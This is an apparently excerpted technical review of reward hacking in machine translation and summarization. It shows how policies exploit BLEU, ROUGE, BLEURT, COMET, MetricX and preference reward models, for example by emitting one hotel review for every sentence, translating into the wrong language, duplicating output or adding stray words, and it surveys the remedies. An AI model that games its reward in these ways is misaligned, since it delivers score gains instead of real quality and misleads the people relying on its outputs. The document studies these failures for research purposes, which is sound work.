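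Reinforcement learning can go further. If every ordinary answer scores 0.5 and the worthless one scores 1, the best policy under a KL penalty (which weights answers by $e^{R/\beta}$) raises the worthless answer's probability from 0.1% to 13% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. Training can reinforce the answer only after sampling it, but a run of 200 steps with 512 answers each would sample it about 100 times even if its probability never rose. In a GRPO group of eight where the other seven answers all get the same lower score, its advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, so each time it is sampled, the update makes it more likely.

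Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward through a flaw like this. Over-optimization is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Yan and colleagues found such a flaw in BLEURT, where certain "universal translations" score well whatever the source sentence is. Word overlap has more ordinary flaws, which researchers began to find soon after they started using it as a reward.

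### Higher BLEU, the same ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale attempt. Google first trained a model on reference translations until it stopped improving. It then continued with a mixture of the SFT objective and the expected reward. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant that Google called GLEU. It pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall:

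$$\text{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the candidate}},\ \frac{\text{matching n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right)$$

The dangerous answer "do take ibuprofen with warfarin" has 14 sequences of one to four words, and the reference "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" has 18. They share 11, so GLEU is 11/18, or 0.61. The safe answer "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen" shares only the two drug names and scores 0.11. GLEU doesn't need smoothing, but it ranks these two answers the same way BLEU does.

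Google had people rate English-to-French translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6. Each of the two neural systems below combines eight models.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Google's researchers suggest that the ratings didn't rise with BLEU because the sample was too small, the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or BLEU doesn't match what people see as quality. The second reason is plausible, since Lavie and colleagues found that raters were unlikely to see a difference when the gap was under 3 BLEU points. But the table allows a rough check. Going from the phrase-based system to the first neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81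 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the rating, which instead fell by 0.02.

For English to German, the BLEU gain of about 0.4 points on the development data also didn't carry over to the test set, where the average for single models fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

Part of the French gain also did not require a reward. On the development data, the SFT model scored 30.3 and the reward-trained model 32.0. Google then adjusted the search for the best translation so that it no longer favored short outputs or skipped parts of the source. This raised the SFT model to 31.4 and the reward-trained model to 32.2, cutting the gap from 1.7 points to 0.8. Reward training had apparently taught the model to translate the whole sentence, which is a real improvement, but a small change to the search achieved much of it.

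These results cast doubt on whether reward training improved the translations or only their BLEU scores, so Google left it out of its experiments on its much larger production data.

### Words that pay without a sentence

Google's raters saw no harm from reward training, but a year later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher's *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reported a case where raters did. The researchers trained a model to summarize news articles with SFT, with ROUGE-L as the only reward (starting from the SFT model), and with a mixture of the two. Five crowdworkers then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

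| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. (The paper's abstract reports both the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, but these belong to different models.)

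One of the articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button. The ROUGE-trained model's summary opens with a sentence close to the article's own and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends in single words such as "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.0, higher than the SFT model's summary (41.6) and the mixture's (44.0).

The formula for F1 shows why stray words can pay. Let $M$ be the number of matching words, $c$ the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Then F1 is $2M/(c+r)$. If the policy adds one more word, which has a probability $q$ of adding a match, the expected score becomes

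$$\frac{2(M+q)}{c+r+1}$$

This is higher than before whenever $q > M/(c+r)$, which is half the current F1. The ROUGE-trained model had an average ROUGE-L of about 0.39, so any word with a better than 20% chance of matching is worth adding. A common word such as "in" or "the" may well have that chance, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. Paulus and colleagues don't analyze the problem this way, but they found that short, cut-off sentences near the end were the most common readability problem. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

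SFT counteracts this. In the references, "Lewis Hamilton has" is followed by a verb, not a period, so the SFT part of the loss makes the fragment less probable. The mixture kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and beat SFT on both human ratings. A ROUGE reward can therefore help when something else keeps the text readable. On New York Times articles, the mixture kept nearly all of the gain (47.03 against 47.22, up from 44.26 with SFT), but people didn't rate those summaries. Böhm and colleagues later got higher ratings by replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from people, so ROUGE isn't the best available reward even if it improves on SFT.

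Paulus and colleagues used a training algorithm that Rennie and others had developed for image captioning. For each input, it compares a sampled output with the output the model produces by always choosing the most probable next word. Training makes the sample more probable only if it scores higher. Captioning researchers used this kind of training to raise CIDEr scores, but the captions became less varied.

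Longer answers give a system more chances to match words in the reference without answering the question. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that writes paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It reached first place on the public leaderboard, with a ROUGE-L of 23.2 in its best-scoring version. But they also found that repeating the question many times, or submitting a random answer from the training data, scored higher than some real systems, including RAG, which had 14.1 on the leaderboard.

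In one example, a user asks how to shield electronics from solar flares. An unrelated answer about internet "fast lanes" scores 19.4, while a person's detailed answer about metal containers scores 18.6. A rambling generated answer that keeps repeating how expensive the equipment is scores 24.8. The system that generated it also outscored the human answers overall, although people preferred the human answers by 68% to 14% in one comparison and 72% to 17% in another, with the rest ties.

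Krishna and colleagues used ROUGE-L only for evaluation, so they didn't observe a policy learning to exploit the metric. But a policy that started with RAG's ROUGE-L score and was rewarded only for ROUGE-L could raise its score by repeating the question.

### Did the models learn from the reward?

A rise in BLEU score after training with a BLEU reward doesn't prove that the reward caused it. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English translation model with a BLEU reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

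A constant reward contains no information, and its average effect on the weights should be zero, but training takes too few samples for the effects to average out. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With a reward of 1, sampling the second token lowers the first token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) nine times as much as sampling the first token raises it, so the effects cancel on average. But training seldom visits the same point in the same sentence more than a few times. Over five visits, there is a 59% chance that the model samples only the first token, and then every update makes that token more probable. Most of the model's distributions therefore become peakier, with more of the probability on tokens that were already the favorites. After training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy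 of the next-token distribution had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues point to earlier work in which making a language model's distribution peakier brought gains similar to those from a more elaborate training method.

They also used a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens to test how well this kind of training finds better words. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable one only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps. A policy can't learn from a good word that it never samples, and in the real translation model, when the reference's token wasn't the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

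Minimum risk training had similar trouble in the simulations. Choshen and colleagues also proved that its common form, which rescales the probabilities of the sampled candidates to add up to 1, doesn't maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, the model has a single parameter whose best value is 0.25, but training settles near 0.295. The expected reward there is about 0.5605, slightly below the maximum of 0.5625.

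*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes the peakiness explanation. In its experiments, gains in BLEU didn't coincide with increases in peakiness. Rescaling the rewards, for example, improved BLEU without making the distribution any peakier than ordinary policy-gradient training did. Peakiness therefore can't explain every gain, but this doesn't refute the constant-reward result.

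It is less clear how far that result applies to current methods. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant from the BLEU reward to bring its average to zero, their model stopped learning, although this normally speeds up learning. GRPO also subtracts the average reward, within each group of samples, so a constant reward would produce no update. Chang and colleagues nevertheless trained chat models successfully with BLEU and GRPO. Their models had much better pretraining, so the samples probably already included good answers for the reward to reinforce.

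### ROUGE against a learned preference reward

Stiennon and colleagues compared optimizing ROUGE with optimizing a reward model. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the post's author as the reference. Labelers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on these choices. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this reward to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised fine-tuned model ten times larger.

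The researchers also measured how often various scores agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a score couldn't do well just by rating a better model's summaries higher.

| Score | 1.3B SFT model's summaries | 6.7B SFT model's summaries | 6.7B preference-trained model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
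| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B SFT model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

On the best model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers no more often than chance. Part of this drop in agreement arose because labelers also agreed less with each other on these summaries, perhaps because fewer of them had obvious faults. But the reward model still agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did, even though the policy had trained against that reward model. On summaries from both of the larger models, picking the longer summary agreed with labelers at least as often as ROUGE did.

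Log probability under the SFT model measures how closely a summary fits what that model learned from the references, and it also fell below 50%. So at least one reference-based signal besides word overlap becomes uninformative as summaries improve.

Stiennon and colleagues tested this directly by sampling $N$ summaries per post, up to 2,048, from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and keeping the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. Labelers then compared the selected summaries with the references. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller $N$ and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then declined faster. A search of this size is a severe test of any score, because at $N = 2{,}048$ a worthless answer that has a perfect score and appears once in 1,000 samples would be selected 87% of the time.

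These results favor preferences over the references in this data set, but they don't show how preferences would compare with better references. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, while the references were just the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues considered it too expensive to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality reference summaries for training.

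### The reward model breaks down too

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately over-optimized against an earlier version of their reward model. They trained policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

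The KL divergence from the SFT model measures how far a policy has moved. For best-of-$N$ it is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 6.6 for $N = 2{,}048$. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. With $\beta = 0.10$ the divergence was 3.8, with 0.07 it was 9.4, and with 0.05 it was 19.0, so halving the penalty took the policy five times as far. (PPO also moved further than best-of-$N$ to reach the same average reward, although people judged the results to be of similar quality.) The researchers print summaries from a policy with a divergence of 250. For a man of 28 who wants to learn gymnastics, its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The gist is still there, but no labeler would choose this style.

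The finished reward models had flaws that a policy could exploit. In one test, people edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit lengthened the summary, the model did so 89.2% of the time, about as often as people preferred the improved version (88.6%). When the edit shortened the summary, the model did so only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. (The paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for shorter edits.) The model also scored a post's title above the title repeated twice in only 58.4% of cases.

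A smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, handled the repeated title better, at 84.6%. However, it usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added to the end, even for posts that didn't ask for advice. The larger model usually got this right.

Still, these models learned more important distinctions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. ROUGE-1 would give both versions the same score, because swapping two names doesn't change which words the summary contains.

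### Hacking a reward model in 2026

Policies can still hack preference reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks: replying to counseling patients, with a reward model based on psychologists' judgments, and writing short stories, with a reward model based on readers' preferences. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell. The table also includes Dynalize, the method the paper proposes, which adds penalties during training.

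| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

These are benchmark scores, not human ratings, and outsiders can't repeat the counseling half of the experiment because the company Sword Health keeps the data and reward model private. But the changes in the text are easy to recognize. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

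Neither habit is a mistake in a single answer. A person comparing two replies to one patient has no reason to penalize one for opening with "Okay", and can't tell that hundreds of others do too. The reward model was trained on such comparisons and scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect the repetition either. In counseling, the replies mainly became less natural. The benchmark's naturalness score fell from 3.29 at the best stage of training to 2.52 near the end, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

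Scoring against a reference would have at least partly prevented the "galactic" habit. An overlap metric rewards that word only when the reference for that prompt contains it, and otherwise the word lowers precision. The habits that raise an overlap score are those that fit almost any reference, such as using common words and writing to a length that scores well.

The habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. The policy wrote out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that this matters for safety because researchers monitor models by reading their reasoning.

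Dynalize looks for such habits while training is under way. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their rewards, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A second language model checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

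Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 point means the reward model predicts that people will prefer that answer 73% of the time. The penalty for two extra bad habits cancels this lead. The penalties raised the best benchmark scores and reduced the later decline, but didn't eliminate it.

The more obvious remedy is to fix the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling by adding about 15,000 new pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and training a new reward model. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one. The new model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, almost the same as the old one's 78.48%. The policy hacked the new reward model as well, mostly through different habits.

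## Do learned metrics have the same weaknesses?

Learned metrics largely fix one weakness of word-overlap metrics, which penalize correct answers for using different words. But they are still imperfect substitutes for human judgment, so a policy can exploit them too. Their flaws are also harder to spot because they lie in a neural network's weights rather than in a readable formula. Researchers have often found these flaws only by optimizing against the metric.

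### Credit for different words

A German sentence describes an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. A translation model rendered this literally as "with announcement", while two professional translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". The example comes from Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, who tested whether learned metrics could steer a model toward translations like the professionals'. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, picking the most central of 1,000 samples per sentence according to a different metric each time. Professional translators then marked the errors, with these results for English to German:

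| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Selected with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| Selected with an older BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.57 |
| Selected with a newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

The BLEURT column uses the newer version. BLEU ranks the human translation below beam search, although the human translation's error penalty is about a fifth as large. BLEURT ranks the two correctly. Selecting with BLEURT also improved the translations, lowering the penalty by about 20%. Major omissions fell from 18 to 7, and major terminology errors from 151 to 98. BLEU still fell by 5 to 9 points, so a drop in BLEU doesn't prove that a translation got worse. From German to English, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

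The table also shows the start of over-optimization. The newer BLEURT scores the translations it selects above the human translation, even though their error penalty is more than four times that of the human translation.

The method made translations worse when the translation model was weaker. Freitag and colleagues repeated the selection with a model a quarter the size and had professionals rate the results from 0 to 6. BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the human rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. A metric can therefore help choose among translations that are mostly good and still fail on a worse set.

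Selecting translations with a metric that needs no reference failed even with the larger model. Two versions of COMET that use only the source and the translation lowered the rating to 4.05 and 3.44, and some of the selected translations were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that comparing the samples with one another protects against this, because an unrelated sentence differs from all the other samples.

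### One hotel review for every sentence

Training can change what a model writes, whereas selection can only pick from what it already writes. Yan and colleagues used minimum risk training to optimize translation models for one metric at a time, in six language directions. The table shows the English-to-German results at the point where each reward peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

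| Reward | Change in the reward | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |

UniTE is a learned metric built on the same pretrained network as COMET. BARTScore scores a text by a pretrained model's probability of generating it, without training on human ratings.

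The BLEURT-trained model had stopped translating. It produced the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version differing by one capital letter for another 386. The review praises the hotel's location and staff, and contains a non-word roughly equivalent to "helphelpful" in English. BLEURT scores it 0.87 when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when the reference is "a". An overlap metric would score it zero against both references.

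Yan and colleagues trace this failure to two causes, one of which is the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily learn to produce one. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same kind of corpus, along with many machine-made variants, which may be why it doesn't penalize such sentences. The researchers inferred this from the data and didn't test it by retraining BLEURT on a cleaner corpus.

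The other cause is the way a metric computes its score. BARTScore rewards text that is easy to generate, and repetition is very easy to generate. After training on BARTScore, the German-to-English model translated 141 different sentences as "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. In another version of the experiment, the model learned an ending that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

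Training with BLEURT as the reward also caused a collapse in English to Chinese translation, but in all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE scores rose along with BLEURT. A developer who tested only translation into English would have concluded that BLEURT was a safe reward.

Training on COMET didn't collapse in any translation direction. BLEU fell from 28.4 to 24.2 for English to German, but Freitag and colleagues saw larger BLEU drops in translations that people preferred. Yan and colleagues didn't collect human ratings, so we can't tell how much of the gain in COMET score reflected better translations. They also point out that their method finds a flaw in a metric only when another metric doesn't share it.

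To repair the BLEURT run, they added a constraint on individual words. One version mixes the reward with the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose and the others held steady. The references for ordinary news sentences aren't hotel reviews, so the SFT term pulls the model away from that answer. Paulus and colleagues had kept summaries readable in the same way, by mixing ROUGE with SFT.

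The other version averages BLEURT with a second metric. BERTScore works well here because it compares sentences word by word, and few words in the hotel review have a good match in a sentence about something else. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of the translations of 3,003 test sentences, which reaches its maximum of $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$ bits when every translation is different. The model trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58, while models trained on BLEURT plus BERTScore, or BLEURT plus COMET, scored 11.55, the same as the human references.

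### Numbers and names

A wrong year in a fluent sentence is harder to spot than a universal translation. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for such errors by sampling 100 translations per sentence and using COMET to select one. For a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, the selected translation gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the right number.

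They checked every mismatched number by hand in translations between English and German, in both directions. Selecting with COMET, the learned metric, produced a higher share of wrong numbers than selecting with BLEU or chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The share of numbers that were actually wrong was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed error ratings.

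To find out why, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the 2020 version's score fell.

| Change | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One digit of a number | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| One letter of a name | −0.056 | −0.064 |
| One letter of an ordinary noun | −0.270 | −0.180 |
| Unrelated sentence | −1.277 | −1.560 |

A typo in a noun lowers the score 11 to 16 times as much as a wrong digit. In a medicine leaflet, misspelling "tablet" would typically lower the score far more than changing the dose from 200 mg to 800 mg. The ratio was similar when Amrhein and Sennrich compared the translations with human references instead of samples.

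An earlier test at WMT had suggested that COMET handles numbers well, since it mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. The two results are compatible because COMET does lower the score for a wrong number, which is enough to rank the correct translation higher when nothing else differs. But the answers in a GRPO group differ in many ways, and slightly better wording can raise the score more than a wrong dose lowers it.

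Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples to its original 640,000. The new examples had corrupted numbers and names, and each was given a lower score. Selecting translations with the retrained version produced fewer mismatches, but still more than selecting with BLEU or chrF++ in most comparisons. They suspect that the pretrained network inside COMET represents different numbers too similarly, a problem that would be hard to fix with a few more examples. The study covers one metric and one pair of languages, and its translation models were small even for 2022.

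Newer metrics also have trouble with text that no competent translator would submit. *MetricX-24* (2024), which describes Google's entry in that year's WMT metrics competition, lists omissions, duplicated text and fluent but unrelated translations as errors that learned metrics can't reliably detect. Google added artificial examples of such errors to its metric's training data, which helped, but this approach hasn't solved the problem for every metric. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that XCOMET, a successor to COMET that was also trained on some artificial examples, gives an empty translation 73.8 points out of 100 and an untranslated copy of the source 82.0. BLEU gives an empty translation 0. The evaluator introduced in *Remedy-R*, a language model that reasons before it scores, gave empty translations nearly 0 without training on any artificial examples.

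### When the reference is wrong

Learned metrics still use references, which have become less reliable. In the WMT competitions of 2022 and 2023, professional raters ranked the human reference first in five of six language pairs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the reference came first in none of the three pairs rated in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year.

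The 2024 English-to-German data included two human references, which made it possible to measure how errors in a reference affect the metrics. Kim and colleagues treated the second reference as a translation to be scored and kept only the 288 segments where it had no marked errors. The first reference was also clean in 73 of these segments and had an error in the other 215. The table shows the correlation between each metric and the human ratings.

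| Metric | Clean reference | Flawed reference |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| XCOMET | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CometKiwi (no reference) | 0.34 | 0.27 |

CometKiwi doesn't use the reference, so its decline must come from differences between the two groups of segments. XCOMET declined by the same amount, which suggests that the flawed references had little effect on it. XCOMET also uses the source text, which can compensate for a wrong reference. BLEURT doesn't use the source, so it can't compensate this way. The comparison covers only one set of translations, but on this evidence recent learned metrics depend much less on a good reference than chrF does.

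Kim and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion from a second experiment, which is that no metric detects swapped names. They kept the translation fixed and deliberately damaged the reference. When they had GPT-5.5 replace names in the reference with other names, XCOMET's score for the translation rose in 27% of segments and MetricX's in 23%. However, chrF rose in 98% of segments, by an average of 43 points out of 100. Putting a wrong name in the reference can't make it share that much more text with a fixed translation. The result looks more like what would happen if the model had swapped names in the machine translation instead of the human reference. Until someone explains it, the experiment provides little evidence about whether metrics detect swapped names.

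Kim and colleagues also replaced each reference with a translation into a third language. MetricX, which scores on a 25-point scale, fell by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.1 when the reference was a neighboring sentence in the right language. They count this tolerance as a fault. One could defend it, since the reference still has the right meaning, but it becomes a serious problem if the metric is just as tolerant when the translation being scored is in the wrong language.

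### Why a second metric is weak evidence

A developer who has optimized a system for COMET may know not to trust its COMET score and check the result with a different metric. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested whether this works. They use the term "metric interference" for the problem of using the same metric, or related ones, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. For English-to-Chinese translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 translations of each sentence and used COMET or BLEURT to select one. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which involves no such selection.

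| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 |
| Selected with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 |
| Selected with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 |

Selecting with COMET also raised scores on the related metrics CometKiwi and XCOMET. BLEURT scores fell slightly in this language direction, but in the other three, selecting with either COMET or BLEURT raised scores on both.

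At first sight, this agreement among metrics looks like confirmation. To see why it is weak, suppose each metric's score is the sum of true quality $q$, a bias $b$ that the two metrics share, and an error of its own:

$$m_1 = q + b + e_1, \qquad m_2 = q + b + e_2$$

Suppose also that $q$, $b$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and vary equally from one translation to the next. If the selected translations score 3 points above average on $m_1$, then on average 1 point comes from quality, 1 from shared bias and 1 from the first metric's own error. The second metric shows a gain of 2 points, twice the real improvement. It would still show a gain if the candidates were all equal in quality.

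COMET, BLEURT and similar metrics could easily share biases, because their developers train them on similar human ratings and often start from similar pretrained networks. Pombal and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between COMET's and BLEURT's scores for individual translations. Earlier, Yan and colleagues found that scores from metrics built on the same pretrained network moved together during training.

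The fall in chrF doesn't prove damage either, as Freitag and colleagues' human ratings showed. Individual sentences provide better evidence. Where selecting with COMET left chrF unchanged, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. Under an earlier calibration, a lead of that size would mean that people prefer the system 95% of the time. A comparison with human ratings from WMT 2024 showed the same kind of distortion, so COMET scores were too high for translations selected with COMET.

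LLM judges followed the same pattern. When Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, was used to select Chinese-to-English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. A second judge, InstructScore, also rated the selected translations slightly higher, so a developer who used one judge to check the other would have seen an improvement.

Interference was milder when the metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the 80,000 translations that CometKiwi scored highest out of 10 million. The model scored better on every metric, including BLEU and chrF, than one trained on a random selection. But each metric used as a filter was also biased toward the model trained on the data it had selected, so it was hard to tell which filter was best.

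MintAdjust is a proposed method for correcting the inflated COMET scores of translation systems that used COMET. It learns to predict COMET from a set of other metrics, using systems that never used COMET, and then replaces the affected system's COMET score with the prediction. On WMT 2024 data, this ranked systems and single translations more accurately than the best existing metrics in most language pairs. The correction depends on the other metrics, so a bias that they all share would remain.

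### Closing the holes during training

The same problems appear when developers use learned metrics as rewards for today's language models. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO to reason before translating. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only measure of quality, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. According to the researchers, the model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

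The reward for quality was then the sum of BLEU and COMET, and both scores rose together. A vague paraphrase loses BLEU points, and a different but accurate wording can still earn credit from COMET. In GRPO, the score that varies more within a group has more influence on the update. If two translations score 0.86 and 0.88 on COMET but 0.20 and 0.45 on BLEU, the difference between their sums comes mostly from BLEU, so an equal-weight sum can be closer to a BLEU reward than it looks.

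The final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3 on eight types of text, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.5. Each score is an average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi. The model was trained with two of these metrics as its reward, and the third is closely related, so this is the kind of comparison that Pombal and colleagues warn about.

BLEU can also stabilize a reward learned from preferences. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of video subtitles from a weaker model's, and it reached 99.5% accuracy. When the weaker model was trained on this reward, it began to add content that wasn't in the source. The reward model had been trained only on the weaker model's early mistakes, so it didn't detect the new ones.

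Li and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model after each round on the policy's latest translations. On subtitles this worked at first, but GPT-4o's average rating then slipped from 3.68 to 3.53 in the next round. For WMT texts, they also tried training the reward model to predict each translation's BLEU score. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

| Round | BLEU, preferences only | CometKiwi, preferences only | BLEU, with BLEU prediction | CometKiwi, with BLEU prediction |
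|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 69.6 | 34.8 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 38.6 | 69.7 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 71.9 | 39.4 | 72.6 |

With preferences alone, the two metrics moved in opposite directions. With BLEU prediction, both rose and ended slightly above SFT on the same task (38.8 and 71.4). Li and colleagues didn't use CometKiwi in training, so its rise is somewhat better evidence than a rise in the reward. However, people didn't rate these translations.

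Many languages have few reference translations for computing BLEU, so developers use quality estimators, which are learned metrics that need only the source and the translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX-24 this way to train an 8-billion-parameter model that covers about 100 languages. The estimator's input doesn't specify the target language, and the model learned to exploit this. Training raised the share of its output in the wrong language from 8% to 92%.

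A much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation of every sentence twice. The metric can work with or without a reference and receives all its inputs as one piece of text, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly.

Liu and colleagues closed the holes with two additional checks. A language detector gives any translation in the wrong language the minimum score of −25. Otherwise the reward is

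$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{QE}}(x, y) + 20\, r_{\text{WA}}(x, y)$$

where $r_{\text{QE}}$ is the estimator's score, from −25 to 0, and $r_{\text{WA}}$ measures word alignment. To compute it, a separate network looks for pairs of words with the same meaning in the source and the translation. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, recall is the share of the source's words that do, and $r_{\text{WA}}$ is their F1. Invented text lowers precision and omissions lower recall. This is much like ROUGE, with the source in place of the reference and meaning in place of spelling.

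| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| Estimator only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Estimator and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

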